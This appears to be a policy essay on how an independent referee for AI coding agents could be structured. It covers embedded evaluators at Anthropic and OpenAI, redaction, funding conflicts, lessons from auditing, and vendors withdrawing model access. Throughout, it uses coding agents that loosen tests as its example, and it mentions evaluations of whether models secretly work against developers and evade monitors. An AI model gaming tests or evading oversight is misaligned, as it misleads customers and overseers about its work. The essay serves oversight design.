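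Even a perfect match would establish less about a coding agent than about a slot machine. A laboratory can calculate a slot machine's long-run payout from its program and prize table, but nobody can calculate from a model's weights how often a coding agent will loosen a test in the refunds module. The referee would still have to estimate that rate by running the agent many times.

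## Who may publish, and how rivals' secrets are kept apart

A referee who examines several vendors learns each one's secrets, and even a careful referee can pass them on. Suppose its staff discover that vendor A stopped its agent from loosening tests by adding a second scoring rule during training. They later examine vendor B, whose agent has the same fault. Even if they lock away every document from A, they can reveal its secret by asking B's engineers whether they have tried a second scoring rule.

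AI companies raised this worry in autumn 2026 while negotiating with embedded evaluators, who work inside the companies they examine. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that company employees might watch the evaluators at work, and that a rule might stop anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

The effect of the second precaution depends on whom it binds. If it binds individuals, a referee needs a separate team for each vendor. If it binds organisations, no referee can have staff inside two vendors, and nobody can compare them from the inside. The stricter rule, on organisations, has not become standard practice, though a rule on individuals could still exist. METR lists a stress test of OpenAI's monitoring software on 22 October 2026 and reviews of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October and 5 November. Later in November, METR signed an agreement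 with OpenAI, a month after Anthropic had given six METR staff office space.

### How secrets get out

METR (2026) describes how it keeps information from different companies apart. Staff refer to each unreleased model by a codename such as "playful-panda" and call its developer "playful-panda lab", even when both people talking know the real name. They also make a separate copy of their test software for each evaluation, which only the people working on that evaluation can open. These habits prevent slips and limit the damage from a break-in, but they do much less about what an evaluator remembers when she moves on to the next company.

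In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A referee for five vendors would be a more tempting target, because a thief could get all five companies' secrets from one small organisation.

A published report can leak as well. Suppose the referee wants to hide what share of each vendor's training runs rewarded loosened tests, so it publishes only the average. If m is the average over n vendors and A's own share is a, A can work out the average for the others:

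(nm − a)/(n − 1)

If two vendors' results average 4.5%, vendor A can double that and subtract its own 6% to get B's exact figure, 3%. With five vendors and the same average, A learns only that the other four average about 4.1%. But so few companies train leading models that pooling their results will never hide much.

### From approval to redaction

A company can control what an evaluator publishes by requiring approval of the whole text or by redacting particular facts. Requiring approval gives the company much more power, because it can block an unwelcome conclusion without having to explain which secret it is protecting.

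OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces extracts from contracts that required testers to get written permission before publishing. The contracts also treated anything a tester discovered by using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI explained that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol the following June, OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve METR's post.

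In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October, according to Reuters' sources. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, one of those evaluators said.

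The companies disputed part of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it did not want the right to approve the full text but would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

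The evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter in September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. The signatories want independent control of findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR added that developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and should let evaluators disclose redactions and limits on access.

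Evaluators had little besides public pressure to back up these demands. In late September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page voluntary pledge promises independent evaluation but doesn't set terms for it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. OpenAI also cited the lack of standards in November when critics attacked its terms.

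### The agreements of October and November 2026

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It sorts evaluators into three tiers, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, which only METR has so far. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, which Anthropic pays, is also preparing to evaluate Anthropic's models.

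OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce and METR. Apollo had already helped design some of OpenAI's tests for the 2025 exchange with Anthropic. Goodfire analyses what happens inside models, and Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests. Most of the OpenAI entries below come from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and quotes much of OpenAI's announcement and of Apollo's terms. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some point in its training.

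| Evaluator | Duration | Scope | Access | Publication and redaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | No end date reported | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object publicly |
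| SecureBio at Anthropic | One review | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Limited (first tier) | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months, team of six | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems; pre-approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
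| METR at OpenAI | Not reported | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Publishes after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, and some researchers | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
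| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of the six. It can comment on how the company behaves, whereas none of OpenAI's four evaluators has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, as Zvi points out. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to the French technology site Clubic.

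But METR is only one of Anthropic's evaluators, and comparing the companies on METR alone makes Anthropic look better than it should. SecureBio, which is in Anthropic's first tier of evaluators, needs permission to publish, while Apollo doesn't need it at OpenAI. A new referee would presumably start in Anthropic's first tier too.

Anthropic lets its evaluators work for rivals, so it withholds its models' architecture from them. It says it will generally try to share the architecture, after internal approval, when an investigation really needs it. Within METR, even researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees.

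OpenAI restricts conversations more tightly. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She says only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

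Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a scoring rule gave full points for loosened tests. Apollo could look for the rule in the training data it has access to. If it couldn't find it, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. OpenAI could decline, but Apollo could then report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions. This requirement prevents Apollo from publishing unverified claims as fact, but asking for confirmation reveals to OpenAI what someone told Apollo, and OpenAI could perhaps guess who.

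Several of these terms were provisional when OpenAI made its announcement. METR's second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring software, still depended on agreement about its scope. Transluce and OpenAI intended to run another assessment, with broader access, for about eight weeks in early 2027.

None of the six assignments covers a coding agent working on a customer's code. Apollo's comes closest, because it includes testing the claim that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. An evaluator with similar access could investigate whether training rewarded a coding agent for loosening tests.

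### What redaction did to one report

A METR report on Anthropic from 5 November shows what an evaluator can publish without facing a veto. From mid-August to late October, Anthropic gave METR internal data so that METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR also interviewed employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began before the embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it, but had similar redaction rules.

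METR could state its main conclusions freely, including unwelcome ones. It found that Anthropic's public risk report for August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

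According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that the gaps are large and roughly where they are, but they have to trust METR's judgment on the main question.

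This kind of trust is easier to justify when the evaluator also assesses the redactions. In March, METR (2026) read the original version of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and reviewed the company's decisions about what to withhold. A referee could do this for every vendor and tell customers whether any of the withheld passages would change its conclusions.

### The case for secrecy, and the reply

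Anthropic argues that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and that other details, such as how it trains its models, are commercially sensitive. McCandlish wrote in his response to METR that revealing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" and make the dangers METR worries about worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his response.

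Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider can. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its regulator, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators.

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that without standards, companies can use their control over access to influence what evaluators report. She said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost". The report on the Hugging Face attack supports her point. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings, but said the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Giving evaluators the final say over the text doesn't remove this pressure,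 because a company can still decline to invite them back.

McCandlish's argument is strong for the report he was defending, because explaining what made research faster also tells rivals how to speed up their own, but it is much weaker for most findings about coding agents. If a referee reports that A's agent loosens tests in 6% of tasks, B learns nothing about how to build a better agent. A method of getting past A's safety classifier is more dangerous to publish, but the referee can withhold it until A has had time to fix the problem, as Google's Project Zero does with software flaws. The scoring rule that solved A's problem is a real trade secret, and customers don't need to know it to choose between the two agents.

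### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. The three were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Some of the work in question involved an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

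Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He also said that talking to METR was his job. The researchers' open letter says that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring, removed sensitive details from material before he shared it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

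OpenAI rejected this account on 9 October, saying that an internal investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described in their letter. The company didn't describe the breach. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that reason. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the statement in full.

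The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs over how they handled information, at least one of them over his dealings with an evaluator. They don't know exactly what was allowed, so a cautious engineer will say less to Apollo. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access an overpromise that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back". Korbak is not a neutral witness, but the published terms do allow much less access than an employee has.

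A referee could reduce this problem with a written rule that lists the subjects employees may discuss and commits the vendor not to punish them for doing so. The vendor would give up some control over what its staff disclose, and the rule would help only if someone outside the company could hear complaints about breaches.

### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain has tried a similar arrangement with a single supplier. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held high-level British security clearances and could read the source code of equipment used in British networks.

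In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect checking itself, so the government set up an oversight board the following year. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre came to chair it, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair and members from government and the British phone companies that bought the equipment. The board published its own annual reports and had the accounting firm Ernst & Young check each year whether Huawei's centre was operating independently of the company's headquarters.

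The board's first three reports were reassuring, but in 2018 it said it could give only limited assurance that the risks were under control. One reason was that the staff couldn't confirm that the source code they had read was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's process for turning code into finished software didn't reliably produce the same result twice.

The 2019 report was harsher. The centre found serious faults in Huawei's engineering, and the board saw no material progress on the problems it had raised a year earlier. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, so fixing a flaw in OpenSSL would have meant finding and replacing every affected copy. The National Cyber Security Centre attributed the defects to poor engineering, not to interference by the Chinese state. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion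 on improvements, but the board wanted to see results before expressing any confidence.

In July 2020 the government told phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of that year and to remove it from their networks by the end of 2027. The immediate cause was new American sanctions that restricted Huawei's supply of chips, though the centre's reports had already weakened Huawei's case. Officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for equipment built with replacement parts.

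The centre shows that evaluators paid by a supplier can produce damaging findings when a separate body decides what to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have no equivalent of the oversight board. METR can complain in public if it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, but nobody can overrule Anthropic.

The centre is a poorer guide to keeping rivals' secrets apart, because it examined only Huawei. Britain had no similar centre for Nokia or Ericsson, so a phone company that read about the 70 copies of OpenSSL couldn't tell whether other suppliers' software was tidier. A referee for coding agents could give customers that comparison, but only if it could hold several suppliers' secrets at once.

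### Separation rules for a referee with several vendors

A referee could combine several of the following rules.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody works inside two vendors at once, and evaluators wait six months before moving between them | An evaluator taking fresh knowledge to a rival | More staff, and fewer people who can compare vendors |
| Evaluators ask every vendor the same questions, written before the first visit | Questions that reveal what a rival has done | Difficulty following up unexpected leads |
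| Records stay on the vendor's own systems | Theft of several vendors' secrets from the referee | Less choice of analysis tools |
| Each vendor withholds agreed categories, with exceptions on request | Leaks of the most valuable designs | Some causes remain unknown |
| Vendors' employees may watch evaluators handle documents, but not interview staff | Copying of confidential files | Less protection for secrets that come up in interviews |
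| An arbiter with no ties to any vendor settles disputes over redactions by a deadline | Excessive redaction | One more person who knows the secrets, and vendors lose the last word |

The first rule is expensive. If five vendors each need a team of six, the referee needs 30 evaluators. If each evaluator spends 18 months inside a vendor and then waits six months before joining another, only three-quarters are available at any time, so the referee has to employ 40. Those who are waiting could still work on tests that require no inside information.

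Separate teams may also judge by different standards. If A's team reports 12 serious faults and B's reports 7, A may have the worse agent or the more thorough examiners. The referee could give both teams the same made-up session records containing 50 known faults. If A's team finds 45 and B's finds 30, the difference between the two reports is probably due to the examiners.

METR had to rely on an OpenAI model when it analysed transcripts of OpenAI's agents, and keeping records on the vendor's systems makes this problem harder to solve. To check the analysis with a competitor's model, the referee would have to send the vendor's records to the competitor's servers or persuade the competitor to let its model run on the vendor's systems. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would avoid both but might analyse the transcripts less well.

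The referee also needs a rule for comparisons in which vendor A redacts a figure that vendor B allows. If the referee removes the figure for everyone, the most secretive vendor decides what customers can learn about all of them. The referee would do better to publish B's figure and mark A's as withheld, provided B agreed to disclosure before seeing how the two compared.

If the payment firm only wants to know how often the two agents loosen tests, much of this machinery is unnecessary. The referee can run both agents on a dummy refunds service without learning any vendor's secrets. One team could do this for all the vendors and publish without asking them to approve the text, though their terms of service would still apply. The teams inside the vendors would handle the remaining questions. They could send the common team their conclusions in a fixed format, with a note of what they could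 and couldn't see, and leave the underlying evidence inside the vendors.

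## Who pays for the referee, who owns it and who can cut it off

A referee that is free to publish still has to pay its staff. If vendor A chooses and pays its referee each year, the referee knows that it may lose next year's contract if it reports 12 serious faults. Most auditors work under a similar arrangement, and economists have tested what happens when it changes.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

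Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the factory's waste water and smoke, and reports to the state regulator. The rules are otherwise strict on paper. An audit firm can work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify it for a false report.

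Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment with 473 factories around two cities. They randomly placed about half in a reformed system with four parts:

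1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

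The other factories kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 7% of readings for dust and soot from boiler chimneys were above the legal limit, but 59% of repeat readings at the same factories were above it. The auditors put 73% of their readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

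About six months after the last audit visits, the factories in the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This result is less secure than the one about false reports, because a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings shrank the gap to 0.11, though the researchers give reasons to think the extreme readings were real. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, who faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

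### Why the trial can't credit one part of the reform

The experiment compares factories that got all four parts of the package with factories that got none, so it can't show how much each part contributed to the improvement. Testing every combination would take 16 groups. With 473 factories, each group would have about 30, which is too few to detect any but very large differences.

The parts probably also depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors could win work by being known as lenient, even with occasional repeat checks. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings or accept a bribe. If the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, even a randomly assigned auditor would have a reason to skip some of it.

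Some audit firms worked in both halves of the trial at once, and they reported more pollution at factories in the reformed system than at the others. The improvement therefore didn't come from the reform attracting firms that were already more honest.

When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution in the reformed group also jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend, which suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own. But every factory in that group got it on the same date, so the trial had no comparison group with only the other three parts. A referee that adopted only the central pool couldn't count on getting the same results.

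### Who pays AI evaluators now

METR, which has evaluators inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, refuses payment from AI companies and relies mostly on donations. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of charitable funders, as METR's share of a larger project with the research organisation RAND. METR says a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

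METR's *Why donate?* page also rules out donations that employees of leading AI companies make or direct. In an undated post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, was open to gifts from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. The stricter rule is presumably the current one, since the donation page mentions a report from May 2026.

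METR still benefits from the companies, which let it use their models for free, as OpenAI did during the Hugging Face investigation. Huo quotes METR's disclosure that such access and its work on unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with them.

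AI companies also compete with evaluation organizations for staff. Barnes notes that METR has trouble recruiting partly because AI companies now pay so much. An evaluator who hopes to work for vendor A next year has a reason to go easy on it, even if her current employer has never taken A's money.

Refusing payment doesn't guarantee a referee control over what its report says. METR reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

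Accenture has a much closer financial relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic pays it directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Huo reports that the group promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, and that neither company's press release about the evaluation addressed the potential conflict of interest. A critical report could make Claude harder to sell, so Accenture could lose more than the evaluation fee.

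This doesn't prove that Accenture will soften its findings. But Gujarat's auditors falsified readings even though they could lose their certification, and AI evaluators don't yet have binding common rules. Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that includes questions about conflicts of interest, but disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it. The evaluators' open letter went further, arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic concedes that funding standards are still unsettled, and it has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

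Donors can influence an evaluator too. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress and runs benchmarks, lists in *Funders* a single grant of $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. A donor that sells no coding agent has no obvious reason to prefer one vendor's agent to another's. But it may have strong views about how dangerous AI is, and an evaluator that depends on its money might hesitate to publish results that contradict those views.

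### A shared fund and a random draw

A shared fund would weaken any one vendor's threat to stop paying. Suppose the referee costs $10 million a year and vendors pay in proportion to their sales. If a vendor with 40% of sales leaves after a bad report, the referee loses $4 million a year. A $10 million reserve would keep it running at full size for two and a half years, which should be long enough to find other money. If five vendors paid equal fees, losing one would cut the referee's income by only 20%, but a small vendor might not be able to afford its share.

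Duflo and colleagues funded the pool in the Gujarat trial with money they had raised for the study, so the trial doesn't show whether companies would keep paying into a fund that finances unwelcome reports about them. The audits were also compulsory, and the regulator could have a factory's electricity cut off, whereas vendors of coding agents could leave the scheme.

The customers could pay instead. A fee of $10 a year for each programmer would raise $10 million from a million programmers, and a payment firm with 400 programmers would pay $4,000. Customers want to hear about faults before they damage their records, so their money creates less of a conflict of interest. But a firm could read the published reports without contributing. Large customers could make payment a condition of their contracts with vendors, who would then collect the fee and pass it on to the fund.

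Random assignment requires several qualified referees and a vendor that can't refuse the result. Suppose four organisations could examine vendor A's agent, and A knows that one of them is lenient. A fair draw gives A the lenient referee 25% of the time. If A can reject one result and draw again from the other three, it will reject anyone but the lenient referee, and its chance rises to 50%. With unlimited refusals, A can always get the referee it wants.

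Huo quotes an estimate that only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, and only some of them could examine a coding agent. Each new referee also has to learn the vendor's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to get to know a client, and the same would make sense for referees of coding agents.

Repeat checks would be easier to copy than the random draw. After the referee has read 1,000 of A's session records, a second organisation could read 200 of them without knowing what the referee found. Session records don't change between readings, as pollution can between visits, so the two organisations can settle a disagreement by looking at the evidence together. The fund could then pay the referee for accuracy. It shouldn't pay for each fault reported, because that would give the referee a reason to report harmless changes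 as violations.

### When a vendor buys the test

Funding from many sources won't keep a referee independent if a vendor can buy the referee or its tools. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software tests AI systems for problems such as leaks of private data, misuse of tools and hidden instructions that trick an agent into disobeying its user. OpenAI says more than a quarter of the 500 largest US companies use the software.

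OpenAI said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in businesses, once the deal closed. This could help customers, who would be more likely to run tests that come with the platform. The deal would also make OpenAI the owner of a widely used tool for testing its own products and its competitors'.

OpenAI could then favor its own models without falsifying any result. Its staff could see new tests early and fix their models' weaknesses before other vendors knew what the tests covered. They could also put more effort into tests that competitors' agents tend to fail. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done either. It promised to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source version. That gives customers some protection, because outsiders can read the code and continue an independent copy if they dislike a change. The promise doesn't cover every feature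 OpenAI may add to Frontier.

A testing company is also cheap by this industry's standards. OpenAI didn't disclose the price of Promptfoo, but investors reportedly valued the company at $86 million in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. That is less than 3% of the $3 billion OpenAI had discussed paying for the coding agent Windsurf.

Coding platforms can change hands just as suddenly. Ramzanali and Rajan describe how, after the Windsurf deal failed, Google paid $2.4 billion in an arrangement that brought it Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders, and Cognition bought the rest of the company. SpaceX later became the owner of Cursor. The payment firm should therefore ask who owns its referee now and whether a vendor could buy it. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, and its charter could forbid it from transferring its tests to any company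 that sells a coding agent.

### Anthropic's transfer of Petri

Anthropic moved a test in the opposite direction. In October 2025 it released Petri, a free set of tools for testing AI models for deception and other bad behaviour. An auditor model invents a situation and talks to the model being tested, then a judge model scores the conversation. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

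Anthropic then handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that makes evaluation tools (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 8 May 2026). Anthropic said it wanted Petri to be independent of any AI company so that people would accept its results as neutral. This also benefits Anthropic, because a good score for Claude is more convincing when Anthropic doesn't control the test.

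The version released with the transfer would suit a referee of coding agents better than the original, because an add-on called Dish runs the test with the instructions and harness the model would have in real use. This should reduce the problem Anthropic had in 2025, when it tested OpenAI's models in software built for Claude.

The transfer still leaves some dependence on vendors. Anthropic's announcement doesn't name Meridian's funders, and a nonprofit that owns a test can still need a vendor's money. Petri also needs models to act as auditor and judge. If a referee uses Claude for both jobs, it can run Petri only as long as Anthropic allows it access.

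### How suppliers have withdrawn access

A supplier may cut off a company's access to its models because of press reports alone. Anthropic ended Windsurf's direct access to Claude over reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, a purchase that never went through. Windsurf later offered Anthropic's models again, along with those of several other companies.

Anthropic restricted xAI's use of Claude through Cursor, while Cursor kept its own access. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Anthropic was acting against its customer's customer. A referee that rents Claude through another company could lose access in the same way, because Anthropic could ask that company to exclude it.

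The VentureBeat report that Ramzanali and Rajan cite for this dispute also covered a crackdown on other companies' harnesses that used Claude without authorization. Such harnesses can let a programmer use a flat-rate Claude subscription for work that Anthropic would otherwise bill by usage. Anthropic's consumer terms gave it a contractual reason to object, and the same reason would apply to a referee that tested through personal subscriptions to save money.

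After SpaceX bought Cursor's maker, OpenAI planned to cut the company off in November 2026, even though OpenAI's investment fund had led an $8 million investment in it in 2023. OpenAI postponed the cut-off and then dropped the plan, but by then Cursor's customers had spent weeks not knowing which models they would have.

The disputes over Windsurf and Cursor began when a customer moved closer to a competitor of its supplier, or seemed about to. Neither began with a critical report. A referee that no vendor owns is less likely to provoke a supplier in this way. But if it uses vendor B's model to check vendor A's agent, or takes money from B, A may see it as B's ally.

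Suppliers can also limit access without ending it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with its Astra model before release, but that it received only four. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission finding that a large cloud company gave a startup lower priority for its best chips to serve an AI company it had partnered with. A referee would see slower service in its timing records, but would find it harder to notice if a supplier swapped in a less careful model under the same name, which is another reason to repeat a fixed set of tasks regularly.

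### What a lost model does to a referee's results

Suppose the referee uses vendor A's model to read session records from all the vendors' agents. Vendor B's agent loosens tests in 5% of sessions, and A's model detects 60% of those cases, so the referee reports a rate of 3%. A then withdraws its model. The replacement detects only 40%, so the referee now reports 2%. B's agent seems to have improved by a third, although it hasn't changed.

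The referee can correct for this if it knows what share of faults each model misses. It can plant known faults in a set of session records, measure the share that the model finds, and divide the reported rate by that share. If the model finds 40% of the planted faults and reports a rate of 2%, the true rate is 5%, assuming no false alarms. But if the referee planted only 100 faults, the 95% margin of error on the 40% would be about 10 points. The corrected rate could then be from 4% to nearly 7%, which is too wide a range for customers to tell whether B's agent had become better or worse.

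A referee that pairs models from two vendors would also catch fewer errors if it lost one vendor's model. In the earlier illustration based on Song's experiment, the share of errors caught would fall from about 57% to 40%.

Losing permission to run A's coding agent would hurt the referee more than losing A's model as a reader of session records. Another model could read the records, but testing another agent wouldn't show how A's behaves. The payment firm and other customers could still supply their own session records, which would show many ordinary faults. But the referee could no longer give A's agent the same 200 tasks as B's or try to provoke risky actions.

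### Neutrality rules and open models

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a ban on unreasonable discrimination among similar customers, which would also keep a model provider from unfairly favoring its own products. A provider could still charge more for faster service, as long as it offered the same terms to everyone in the same position. They argue that the rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. They expect little from voluntary promises. They would prefer that Congress pass the rule as a law, because a Federal Trade Commission regulation would probably face a court challenge and antitrust lawsuits would have to address one provider at a time.

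Whether the rule protects a referee would depend largely on who counts as a similar customer. A referee that uses Claude to read session records is much like any company that uses it to analyse documents, so the rule should protect that referee. It might not protect one that tests Claude's safeguards, because of the exception for security risks. The rule covers only access that a provider sells to outsiders, so it wouldn't entitle a referee to unreleased models or a vendor's internal records.

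Ramzanali and Rajan argue that even a temporary leader can do lasting damage to companies that depend on its model. They are replying to people who doubt that such a rule is necessary, since competitors can quickly overtake a provider that treats its customers badly. Their argument is convincing for a startup that loses its users in a week, and also for a referee, whose yearly comparisons depend on having the same model for a long time.

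Until such a law exists, the referee could ask for similar terms by contract. Each vendor could promise to give a year's notice before withdrawing a model, to charge the ordinary price, and not to end the referee's access because of a published finding. The referee could name in its reports the vendors that had refused. A vendor might still break its promise, but it would then owe the public an explanation.

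An open-weight model protects the referee without relying on the developer's promises. Once the referee has downloaded the model, the developer can't slow it down, change it or switch it off. The licence still matters, because some developers attach conditions to their open models. Ramzanali and Rajan note that a developer could in theory use those conditions to treat customers differently.

An open model may also find fewer faults than the best commercial ones. Reading more records helps only partly, because a model that fails to recognise a certain kind of loosened test will keep missing it. The referee could therefore use commercial models for most of its work and have the open model read a sample of the same records from the beginning. If A then withdrew its model on five days' notice, the referee would already know how the open model compared with it and could continue with the open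 one. The referee's copy of the open model would also stay the same from year to year, which no vendor offers with a model on its own servers.

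## What follows from a bad finding

Suppose the referee runs an automatic check on 10,000 session records from vendor A's agent, and ten of the sessions contain a serious fault, such as an unauthorized change to live customer records. If the check catches 90% of the sessions with a serious fault and wrongly flags 1% of those without one, it will raise nine real alarms and about 100 false ones. Only about 8% of the alarms will be real.

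Most alarms are false because serious faults are rare. If b is the share of sessions with a fault, r the share of faults the check catches and f the share of harmless sessions it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

br/[br + (1 − b)f]

Here b is 0.001. Even if the referee cut f from 1% to 0.1%, only 47% of the alarms would be real.

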